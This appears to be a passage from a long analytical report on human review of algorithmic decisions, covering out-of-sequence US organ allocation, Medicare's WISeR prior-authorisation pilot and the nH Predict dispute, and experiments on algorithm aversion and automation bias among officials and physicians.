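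The paired kidneys provide a closer test because both came from the same donor and one had already gone to a recipient through the list. If staff left the list because few hospitals would accept that donor's kidneys, the obvious choice for the second was the hospital that had taken the first, but only 14% of the second kidneys went there. The second kidneys spent a median of 24.1 hours in cold storage, compared with 19.4 for the first. After adjusting for differences between recipients, neither patient survival nor survival of the transplanted kidney clearly differed between the two groups.

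Some of this has innocent explanations. The first hospital may have had no other suitable patient, or may not have wanted two risky kidneys at once. One kidney of a pair can have an injury or awkward anatomy that the national data do not record. The second kidney was the right one in 58% of pairs, and surgeons often prefer the left because its vein is longer. The study included only transplanted kidneys, so it cannot show how many second kidneys would have gone unused if staff had kept to the list. But it undermines the claim that poor donor quality explains why staff left the list so early.

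The national discard rate does not support the organisations' case either. A record 27.9% of recovered kidneys went unused in 2023, when out-of-sequence placement was already common. Hooper Lundy's *Health Equity* cites a study in which the discarded proportion rose by 6.8% between 2020 and 2023. But procurement organisations were also recovering more organs from older and sicker donors, which would raise the discard rate even if out-of-sequence placement saved some of those organs.

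Comparing organisations with each other controls for the national trend but not for differences between their donors. Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*, found that organisations that went outside the ranked list more often for livers did not obtain more usable organs per donor. Hospitals that took more livers out of sequence also accepted more offers in general. This suggests staff were calling willing hospitals, but the calls did not visibly increase the number of livers used.

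The evidence for allocating organs out of sequence is most favourable for lungs. In *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that 558 of 7,914 lung transplants between September 2021 and June 2024 were out of sequence. These lungs had travelled further and worked less well before surgery. Their recipients were less ill than other recipients, but even after statistical adjustment they had shorter hospital stays and less early rejection. Surgeons may have been matching difficult lungs to patients strong enough to cope with them. The study cannot show how many of the lungs would have gone unused under the list, or whether sicker patients would have gained more from them.

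The defence is therefore plausible for kidneys that many hospitals have declined, but weak for good kidneys given outside the list after a few refusals. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many organs the practice saves overall. Liyanage and colleagues concluded that the data OPTN collects could not provide one.

### The directive of February 2025

OPTN's reviewers had done little to limit the practice. According to the Times, their committee closed more than 99.5% of out-of-sequence cases without action and in five years never imposed more than its mildest sanction. The committee relied on volunteers, many of them transplant doctors and procurement officials, who had to judge a colleague's motives from limited records.

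On 21 February 2025 the federal health department issued an order to OPTN. According to OPTN's reply, the order required clearer allocation rules, a plan to make members comply with them, public information about any trials of faster placement, and a public tool showing how often patients were skipped. The rules had to define what counts as an offer and ban offers to a hospital rather than to a named patient, which would end open offers in their usual form.

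OPTN supported enforcement but called the problem systemic. It pointed out that the organisations had complained that they sometimes ran out of time to place an organ. CMS replied in 2020 that the allocation rules were no excuse, because a federal regulation lets transplant hospitals give an organ to any suitable patient when it would otherwise go to waste.

The health department has since read that exception narrowly. HRSA's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* quotes the department's advice that the regulation gives this power to transplant hospitals, not procurement organisations, and only for organs that would otherwise be wasted. On this reading, a procurement organisation that left the list because it took the 2020 reply as permission was breaking the rules.

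OPTN expected the main policy changes to take 19 to 36 months after federal approval, but out-of-sequence allocation fell sooner. The government opened a public dashboard on 27 August 2025, which showed that 15.2% of organ allocations were out of sequence in June, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. The share for the whole of 2024 was about 18%. By November, OPTN (2025) described a significant national decline across all organs, with the rate for lungs approaching its level before lung allocation rules changed in 2023. Scrutiny is the most likely cause, since most of the new rules did not exist yet.

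### Overrides missing from the record

A lower recorded rate is good evidence of a change only if staff record what they do. On 2 December 2025, HRSA (2025) wrote to OPTN's president about a practice that Mid-America Transplant had disclosed. Sometimes a hospital accepts an organ for the patient whose turn it is and then gives it to another of its patients, known as the backup. The procurement organisation typically later changes the first patient's "yes" to "no". The final record shows a refusal that never happened and omits the hospital's decision to switch patients.

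HRSA also found that some "yes" and "no" answers had later been changed to bypass codes, and some "no" answers to "yes". The final match-run data keep only the latest answer for each patient, so researchers who use them cannot see the changes.

Staff at 14 organisations told the Times of other gaps. Many made open offers by telephone without entering them in the central system, and several recorded an offer only if the hospital took the organ. If an organisation makes ten open offers and records only the six that succeed, its recorded success rate is 100%, and anyone testing whether open offers save organs will overestimate how well they work.

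The count also depends on the codes used to record skipped offers. Yu and colleagues searched the staff's typed comments for words such as "expedited" and "aggressive" and found over a million skipped offers under the code for "other". Differences in how researchers read the codes may explain why Yu and colleagues counted 3,489 out-of-sequence kidneys in 2023, while the study that Hooper Lundy cites counted 2,927. Even the higher figure may be too low, because some open offers require hospitals to enter refusals for the patients they pass over.

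False refusals could also distort later allocations. OPTN has developed filters that stop hospitals from receiving offers they are unlikely to accept, based on the offers each hospital accepted in the past. If a hospital's acceptance is recorded as a refusal, the hospital looks more selective than it is, and a filter could wrongly exclude its patients from later offers. Polish clerks and homelessness workers hid overrides by changing the answers behind a score, but false refusals may also affect people who were never candidates for the original organ.

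### A formal fast route

Few people in the field think every kidney should go slowly down the whole list. In an interview reported in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026), Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon and co-author of the paired-kidney study, said there was very little debate about the need for some rescue route. The disagreement is over when staff may use it and who gets the kidney.

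OPTN had planned to let organisations test such routes under a temporary policy exception due to expire at the end of 2025. HRSA first delayed the pilots, then allowed planning to resume in February 2025 on condition that OPTN published each protocol and its results. OPTN's kidney committee had meanwhile switched to writing a national rule. According to an undated compliance notice to organisations in The Alliance's *News Center*, no exception for faster placement is approved.

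In August 2025 the committee discussed an objection from OPTN's data advisers to using hours in cold storage as the trigger for a fast route (OPTN, 2025). The computer system cannot establish how long a kidney had been in storage when staff first offered it out of sequence, so nobody could check whether they had obeyed the rule. Another approach is to predict which kidneys will go unused. Cheng, Melcher and colleagues (2026) developed models that update this risk during allocation and used them to assess current out-of-sequence placements. Such predictions would help separate hard-to-place kidneys from ordinary ones, provided the offer records behind them were accurate.

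In January, OPTN (2026) discussed letting several hospitals evaluate a kidney at the same time once it enters the fast route. If three say yes, the kidney would go to whichever of their patients ranks highest on the match run. This would save time without letting staff choose the hospital or the hospital choose the patient, but its fairness depends on inviting every eligible hospital. Workers at LiveOn NY, the procurement organisation in New York City, say it already did something similar after five hours but invited only favoured hospitals.

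By April, a working group had drawn up a definition of "offer" that requires an electronic record, and criteria for kidneys that need faster placement. Parts of the work were still in development or on hold, some because they needed major changes to the computer system. OPTN (2026) reports that out-of-sequence allocation had fallen since 2025 but gives no percentage.

The fall can help test the organisations' defence. If leaving the list was saving many kidneys, discards should rise as the practice declines, after allowing for changes in donors. The evidence so far is rough. The Independent's *Less-than-perfect organs for transplant list recipients is Medicare’s latest proposal* reports that total transplants rose from 48,150 in 2024 to just over 49,000 in 2025, even though fewer people donated after death. That does not suggest a surge in discards, but the total includes organs from living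 donors and does not separate kidneys from other organs.

A formal fast route would also change what the official out-of-sequence rate measures. Kidneys placed through it would no longer count as out of sequence, even if they went to the same patients as before. The rate could then fall even if just as many patients were skipped, so the dashboard would need to report fast-route placements separately.

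The pressure to place organs quickly will continue. CMS's final rule of 3 November 2026 keeps the performance grades and is expected to open 35 territories to competition, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026). An organ procurement organisation can therefore still lose its territory if surgeons transplant too few of its organs, even though HRSA requires it to follow the order of the list.

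## Automated review of treatments in Medicare

Staff who place donor kidneys can depart from the ranked list by entering a code. People who review medical treatments for an insurer formally make the decision, but a heavy workload or a target from their employer may keep them from departing from the software's recommendation. Two disputes have raised this concern in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for Americans who are 65 or older or have disabilities. One is about a pilot that began in six states in January 2026, and the other is about nH Predict, a tool that forecast how long patients in private Medicare plans would need nursing care.

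### The WISeR pilot

Under prior authorisation, a doctor asks the insurer whether it will pay for a treatment before providing it. Private Medicare plans, known as Medicare Advantage, routinely require this. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required it, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026). In June 2025 CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, announced an exception called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It will run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and a different technology company reviews the requests in each state.

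The pilot covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. The services include steroid injections into the spine for back pain, implants that stimulate nerves, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, and skin substitutes used to cover wounds. The pilot excludes emergency care and treatments where a delay could put the patient at substantial risk.

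The case for checking skin substitutes is strong. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports KFF's finding that Medicare's average spending each time a patient received one rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3bn of the $12.3bn that traditional Medicare spent nationwide that year on the services in the pilot.

### From request to refusal

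Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor sends the patient's records to the company, whose software and clinicians check whether the records contain what Medicare's existing coverage rules require. If they do, the company issues a "provisional affirmation", which lasts 120 days. If they don't, a clinician must review the request and confirm that it does not meet the rules before the company issues a "non-affirmation", in effect a refusal. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life, health or recovery.

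The review therefore checks whether a file meets the coverage rules, not how much the treatment would help. A patient who would benefit greatly can still get a refusal because the clinic left something out of the file.

The guide requires a clinician's confirmation only for refusals. Cohere Health, the pilot's company in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to deny care, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot. But a clinician who sees only the requests the software did not approve knows that each one has already failed a check.

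Accounts differ on how much the software matters. An anonymous engineer told Think Global Health that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the AI works much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades. This account comes from a single source and conflicts with CMS's published procedure.

A doctor who disagrees with a refusal has these options:

| Route | What the doctor does | Time for a decision |
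|---|---|---|
| Resubmission | Sends the request again, with better records, as often as necessary | Usually three days, or two in urgent cases |
| Peer-to-peer review | Resubmits and asks to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition | During the conversation or within 24 hours of it |
| Appeal | Treats the patient anyway, bills Medicare, and contests the denial of the claim | Set by Medicare's ordinary appeal procedure |

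Nobody can formally appeal until the patient has had the treatment and Medicare has denied the claim. A patient who cannot risk the bill has to rely on the doctor to resubmit the request for approval.

Doctors can also skip prior authorisation, in which case the company reviews the records after the treatment and before Medicare pays. Since July 2026, doctors with a good record have been exempt from both kinds of review. CMS set the standard at ten or more requests with at least 90% approved, but lets companies accept a lower rate. Virtix Health, the company in Washington, chose 80%, according to its *July WISeR Updates* (2026).

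### What a company earns from a refusal

CMS pays the companies a share of the money that Medicare saves. For each refusal that stands, the payment is

B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

B is the average amount Medicare spends in that area when it covers the treatment. The discount d is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, before the pilot. The quality multiplier q is 1 for a company with a good score on measures such as accuracy and speed, 0.95 for a middling score and 0.9 for a poor one.

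A company earns nothing for an approval. If B is $1,000 and d is 10%, a company with a good quality score earns $225 for a refusal, and one with the worst possible score earns $202.50.

The company loses the payment if it approves the request on resubmission within 120 days or if an appeal succeeds. It also bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that companies therefore have an incentive to decide correctly the first time.

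That depends on how often doctors and patients contest refusals. Suppose that each reversal costs the company $50 in extra work, and that p is the chance that a refusal will be reversed. The company's expected gain from refusing is

225 × (1 − p) − 50 × p

This is positive whenever p is below about 82%. A refusal with a 50% chance of reversal is worth $87.50 on average. The example leaves out CMS's audits and its power to withhold payment or expel a company, which could matter far more than $87.50. But under the formula alone, a company gains as much from a wrong refusal as from a right one if nobody contests it. CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*.

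The payment goes to the company, not to the clinician who confirms the refusal, so its effect on a particular decision depends on how the company manages its clinicians.

### The first year

The best evidence so far is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which compared how many treatments patients received in the six pilot states and in the rest of the country, before the pilot and during its first six months. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15% relative to the other states, and the other services in the pilot by 19.5%. Together these figures imply a fall of about 16%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not need prior authorisation, so a general decline in care is unlikely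 to explain the fall.

The pilot almost certainly reduced treatment, but the study cannot show how. Companies may have refused requests, doctors may have stopped making them, or patients may still have been waiting in June. Neprash said that she and Barnett could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

Their figures also imply that about 70% of the affected visits before the pilot were for spinal injections, although most of the money went on skin substitutes. The strongest evidence of waste therefore concerns skin substitutes, while most of the requests are probably for spinal injections.

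Much less is known about the refusals. In a June 2026 letter, members of Congress complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data on the pilot (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* cites a Washington Post report in which federal and company officials in Texas estimated that 62% of requests there succeeded at the first attempt. For the other 38%, the estimate does not distinguish incomplete files from treatments that Medicare does not cover.

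Delays are better documented. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) reports widespread delays and denials, and complaints that patients were harmed, based on about 1,000 pages that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. According to TechTarget, CMS asked at least four of the six companies in the first three months to explain problems such as slow responses and technical failures, or to submit plans to correct them. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective plan for missing its deadlines.

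Delays for patients could last weeks. Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington state, had back pain so severe that he could not walk. Virtix refused his steroid injection after three weeks, and getting it approved took another four. In Oklahoma, Bill Curry had previously needed only one five-hour round trip to get an injection. This time he learned during the trip that he needed approval, and he had to make the trip again about a month later.

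The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in May 2026 that officials had not followed the proper procedure when they set up the pilot, according to *Trump Admin Using AI to Deny Medical Care for Seniors*. More than 60 members of Congress asked CMS to end the pilot by 31 December, and others introduced resolutions to repeal it. In September a House committee voted down a request for more documents. CMS reportedly plans to extend the pilot to more urgent services, including cancer care and MRI scans.

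### Which claims have evidence

CMS says the pilot will reduce waste without delaying appropriate care. The evidence so far shows that patients are receiving less care, and CMS's own letters to the companies contradict its claim that appropriate care won't be delayed. Some of the problems may fade, since CMS launched the pilot about six months after announcing it and companies were still adding features in the spring. The pilot could still be reducing waste, but measuring the reduction would require checking whether the patients who went without treatment ended up worse off.

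The agency's other main defence is that a licensed clinician must approve every refusal. CMS also says it audits the companies' decisions. Critics answer that busy clinicians are prone to automation bias. CMS's guide sets deadlines for decisions but no minimum time for reading a file. The critics' concern is reasonable, but it is based on experience elsewhere, not on measurements of what clinicians in the pilot do.

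Some evidence suggests that the refusals are often wrong, though it comes from interested parties or other programmes. Hospitals in Washington state told their association that refusals often contradicted clinical criteria and lacked clear reasons, according to the Office of Sen. Cantwell. The letter to CMS cites two federal inspectors' reports on Medicare Advantage. The first, from 2018, found that 75% of appealed refusals were overturned, and the second, from 2026, found that 95% were overturned for care after a hospital stay. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so these rates probably overstate the share of all refusals that were wrong. They also mean that many patients who did not appeal may have missed care that their plan owed them.

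### The dispute over nH Predict

The earlier dispute also concerned care after a hospital stay. nH Predict came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought in 2020. The tool compared a patient with records of earlier patients to forecast how many days of care the patient would need, for example in a nursing home. Such a forecast reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may depend on when their insurers stopped paying as well as on when they recovered.

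In 2023 the news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. Former employees said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target. For a patient with a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average of 50 such patients, staff could exceed the forecasts by ten days in total, and one patient with a serious infection could use up all ten. Like the caseworker in the homelessness model, an employee in that position can make only a few exceptions, but she risks her job if she makes too many.

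UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says its coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This account could be true even if the reported targets existed, because a doctor might apply Medicare's criteria to every refusal while the forecast determined when staff asked the doctor to consider ending a patient's care.

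Families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*, which does not name the insurer, reports the plaintiffs' claim that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, the reversal rate is based on a very small group of patients and cannot be read as the tool's error rate.

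In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. The company had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The judge did not decide whether it had kept that promise.

A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, had refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. According to Mondaq, the subcommittee accused Medicare Advantage insurers of "substituting judgment about medical necessity with a calculation about financial gain". The increase coincided with greater use of automated review, but the pandemic also disrupted hospital care and insurers' procedures in those years, so the figures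 do not show how much nH Predict contributed.

Federal rules that took effect in January 2024 require Medicare Advantage plans to decide whether care is medically necessary based on the patient's own circumstances, including their medical history, their doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A doctor or other health professional with relevant expertise must review any refusal on medical grounds. In February 2024, CMS explained that a plan may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay, but may not end a patient's care based on the prediction alone.

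This rule is hard to enforce by checking paperwork, because a reviewer who always adopts the forecast and then finds a clinical reason for it leaves much the same record as one who studied the patient's notes and agreed.

### When a reviewer can actually say no

A reviewer needs time to reach a different conclusion from the software's. Suppose a clinician has 60 files to review in an eight-hour day, and each takes 20 minutes to read properly. She has the formal power to override the software on every file, but she has time to read only 24. She has to accept the software's result for the other 36 or skim all 60.

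The reviewing clinician also needs information that the software lacks or has misread. Allegheny's call screeners caught many wrong scores because they could open the underlying records. In WISeR, the treating doctor knows the patient best but cannot approve the payment, while the clinician who can approve it may never have met the patient. The peer-to-peer conversation is meant to connect them, but doctors in Arizona reported spending over an hour on the phone to arrange one and then waiting weeks for it. A clear explanation of each refusal would also help, because a doctor who knows which requirement the file failed can send the missing evidence.

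The reviewer must have the authority to approve the request herself. WISeR's clinicians appear to have it, but only within Medicare's coverage rules. They cannot approve a treatment for a patient whom the rules exclude, even if it would help, and regardless of what the software recommends. CMS or Congress would have to change the rule.

The authority to override software is of little use to clinicians who expect to be punished for using it. The alleged 1% target is an extreme example, but Polish clerks also worried about their supervisors when they changed a computed profile. An employer can create the same pressure without mentioning the software, for example by questioning clinicians only when they approve an unusual number of requests. CMS could ban companies from setting targets for refusals or for agreement with the software, and check for such targets in its audits.

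A company could test whether its clinicians judge independently by hiding the software's result from them for a random sample of the files the software had flagged for refusal, mixed in with ordinary requests. A high rate of agreement alone would not settle the question, because the software may be right. If clinicians refused far fewer of the flagged files when they could not see the result, the software would be causing many of the refusals they now confirm. A separate panel could then examine the disputed files to find out whether the software or the clinicians had been right.

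## Experiments on why people reject or follow recommendations

An insurer that hid the software's result from some of its reviewers could learn whether the software changed their decisions, but not why. Experiments can get closer to the causes. A researcher can give two groups the same advice but tell one that it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from an expert. The researcher can also let one group change the advice and require the other to accept it. This control makes the experiments less realistic. Most participants are students or online volunteers, and nobody outside the experiment loses a service because of their choices.

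### Mistakes and the right to adjust

People seem to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey describe their 2015 experiments, in which people were especially reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it err, even when they had seen that it erred less than people did. Participants thought that algorithms weigh information more consistently, but that people are better at learning from mistakes and noticing exceptions. They may therefore have disliked being unable to intervene when a case looked unusual.

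To test this idea, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict how 20 American school students had ranked, on a scale of 1 to 100, in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject and family background. A statistical model used the same facts, and participants knew that its predictions were wrong by 17.5 places on average. Participants earned more money for more accurate predictions. Before starting, they chose whether to rely on their own predictions or the model's. Some could not change the model's predictions, while others could adjust each one slightly or replace up to ten. In a second experiment, people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers.

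| Share who chose the model | No changes allowed | Small adjustments allowed | Ten replacements allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, 288 participants | 32% | 76% (up to 10 places) | 73% |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 participants | 47% | 75% (up to 5 places) | 77% |
| Test scores, 816 participants | 47% | 71% (up to 10 places), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) | Not tested |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could move each prediction by up to two places as when they could move it by up to ten. In the first experiment, participants who were allowed ten places moved predictions by 4.7 on average. People who could make small adjustments also predicted more accurately because more of them used the model, though in the second experiment the difference in accuracy could have been due to chance. Letting people replace ten predictions outright improved accuracy less reliably.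 It brought no gain in the second experiment, partly because some participants made large changes.

In a fourth experiment, 818 people used the model for ten predictions, learned how accurate they had been, and then chose a method for the next ten. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, more tolerant of its errors and more willing to use it again.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same test-score task in Switzerland. Their 292 participants, about half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, chose between predictions from an algorithm and predictions from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Of the participants who had to accept the predictions unchanged, 66% chose the algorithm, so they showed no aversion to it. Allowing participants to adjust the predictions raised that share by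 7 percentage points. But these participants changed 63% of the predictions and made them slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 places instead of 17.4.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose people's own predictions are wrong by 25 places on average, the model's by 17.5, and the model's after human adjustment by 18. If a right to adjust raises the share of people who use the model from 32% to 76%, the average error falls from 22.6 to 19.7. If everyone has to use the model, the right to adjust raises the error from 17.5 to 18. In the Swiss experiment, however, people who rejected the algorithm got equally good predictions from a person, so higher uptake could not improve accuracy. A government whose staff would otherwise ignore a good recommendation therefore has more to gain from a right to adjust than one whose staff already follow it.

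Sele and Chugunova also found that participants were less likely to change the least accurate predictions (60%, against 64% for the rest), and changed them by less. They conclude that people fail as an "emergency brake". This seems too harsh, because participants saw only the facts that the model had used. They had no way to tell if a student with an average profile had scored unusually well on the test. Allegheny County's call screeners could open the records that the software had misread, and they caught many of its errors. The Swiss experiment is better evidence that people add little when they have no more information than the algorithm.

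These results apply only partly to officials. The Swiss caseworkers of 2005 were free to depart from every prediction and still left most of them unopened, so control alone does not make officials use a tool. One difference is that the experimenters paid people for accuracy, while the caseworkers gained nothing from it. A health ministry could still copy the small limit by letting managers move, say, 5% of each recommended budget without giving a reason. But a manager whose programme has lost half its nurses needs to move far more than that, so the ministry would also need a procedure for larger changes.

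Specialists may also reject advice because they are confident in their own skill. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) tested examiners on Barrett's oesophagus, a disease of the gullet, and found that they disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were more confident than novices whether or not the AI was right, and were more likely to change to a wrong answer. This fits the suspicion that overconfidence led Swiss caseworkers to ignore the predictions, but the link between confidence and rejection is only a correlation. Expertise can also justify confidence, as it did for the best bail judges.

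### A Dutch school board

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to an expert. Participants imagined that they sat on the board of a Dutch secondary school that could keep only two of its three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had. They told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate.

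The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which evidence to trust. For about half the participants in the second and third experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher also had a common Moroccan surname, El Amrani. Under selective adherence, participants would be more willing to act on her low score because it fits a stereotype about Moroccan-Dutch people.

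| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | 605 citizens, February 2020 | 904 citizens, March 2020 | 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher with a Dutch name | | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher with a Moroccan name | | 12.3% | 5.0% |

The last two rows include only participants of Dutch descent. In the two citizen experiments, the source of the score made no clear difference, with odds ratios of 0.96 and 1.16 (a ratio of 1 means no difference). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias, which they define as trusting an algorithm more than equivalent human advice. By that definition, people who gave both kinds of score too much weight would show no bias, but these participants probably did not do so, since about nine in ten rejected the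 score. If they believed that the score was 95% accurate, they may have given it too little weight.

The second experiment offers little evidence of selective adherence to algorithms. The odds of dismissal were 50% higher for the teacher with the Moroccan name, but a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. They dismissed 12.9% of teachers with the Moroccan name and 6.2% of those with a Dutch name. Among participants who thought the score came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The experiment was too small to establish that the gap differed between the two groups.

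Better evidence on that point comes from courts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky. In 2011, the state began requiring judges to consider risk scores before trial. Judges were more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. Releases rose at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. The study compared records from before and after the reform, so it can't isolate causes as an experiment can, but the records cover real decisions by trained officials.

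### The childcare benefits scandal

Before the third experiment, a childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm, which included nationality as a factor in its predictions, to choose which applications officials would check for fraud by hand. The authority singled out tens of thousands of families, often because of their ethnic background, and wrongly accused people of fraud. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the strain led to bankruptcies, mental illness and broken families. The national data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory, so human review had not protected these families.

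A parliamentary inquiry published its report in December 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. The survey of civil servants began on 2 February.

The odds that the civil servants followed the algorithm's score were about half the odds that they followed the consultants' score (odds ratio 0.54). This is algorithm aversion, because the researchers had described both scores as equally accurate. The civil servants were also less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name (odds ratio 0.57), the reverse of the result among citizens.

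Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants alert to both algorithms and discrimination. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the two sources of advice was smaller and could easily have been due to chance (6.9% against 8.8%). But nobody had surveyed civil servants before the scandal, so they may always have been warier than other citizens. They also answered through a panel with links to the government, which may have encouraged them to appear unprejudiced.

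The participants in the Dutch experiment were the most like the officials who allocate public money, but their task was less like those officials' work. They made one decision, with no queue of clients and no supervisor, and could reject the score without extra work or penalty. Polish clerks, who had to justify any rejection, rarely rejected the computed profiles, even though many offices considered them useless. The Dutch result is therefore a reasonable guide to what officials think of a score after a public failure, but not to what they do when disagreement takes time.

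### Physicians who could have learned from the results

An official who follows a bad recommendation might discover the mistake from the outcome. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether 223 physicians would do so. In each of two online experiments, physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were false because the drug had the same effect on both groups.

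At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | First experiment, 105 physicians | Second experiment, 118 physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
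| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

The two groups differed in treatment by more than 0.9 standard deviations in both experiments, and in rated effectiveness by about 0.7. These are large effects for psychology. Physicians who thought well of AI, or who judged this system reliable, were not clearly more influenced by its labels.

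In the first experiment, the physicians' average rating of the drug for "low sensitivity" patients was almost exactly right. They overrated it for the other group, perhaps because they left only about three of those 30 patients untreated and so had little to compare with. In the second experiment, a physician who treated the average share of "low sensitivity" patients would have left 19 untreated and seen about 13 of those recover, the same rate as with the drug. That was good evidence that the drug did nothing, yet the average rating for this group was still 47.

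A false label can also produce results that seem to confirm it. With the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would recover and 48% of the others. The gap exists because physicians gave an effective drug to more people in the "high sensitivity" group. An auditor who compared only the recovery rates would wrongly think that the AI had identified the right patients. Employment offices could make the same mistake if they gave more help to clients with promising scores and then counted who found work.

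The physicians' decisions had some justification. They knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system had been tested. Doctors also learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. But Vinas and colleagues point out that caution about overruling a system does not explain why the physicians still misjudged the drug after seeing 60 outcomes.

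The experiments had no group that saw the same labels from a human expert, so they can't show that AI caused the problem. An earlier version with anonymous internet users gave similar results without presenting the classification as the work of AI. The most likely cause is that people trust the categories they are given, whoever supplies them. Wrong advice also affected people's judgements in other experiments, including *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), in which participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system.

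This problem is probably worse for officials who allocate services. The physicians saw every patient's outcome immediately, while a caseworker may never hear whether a client kept a job. The caseworker knows more about the client than the physicians knew about their patients, which could help her notice an odd recommendation. But an agency that wants to know whether its categories are right should not rely on staff to learn this from experience. It could randomly select some clients, treat them without regard to their category, and compare their results.

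### What people prefer and what they do

In a 2022 survey, *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that a physician's judgement should prevail when it conflicts with a well-tested, accurate algorithm. The physicians in the drug experiments gave more weight to an untested label than to what they had seen. The two groups answered different questions, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that surveys predict how professionals will use advice.

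Researchers at City St George's, University of London, compared people's stated preferences for advice with their behaviour, according to *Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей*, a news report by Ракурс. More than 1,250 participants said whether they would prefer advice from a person or from AI, then made investment decisions with real money at stake. They received advice from a randomly chosen source and could revise their decisions. Most disliked AI and preferred a human adviser, but AI advice changed their decisions just as much as human advice did.

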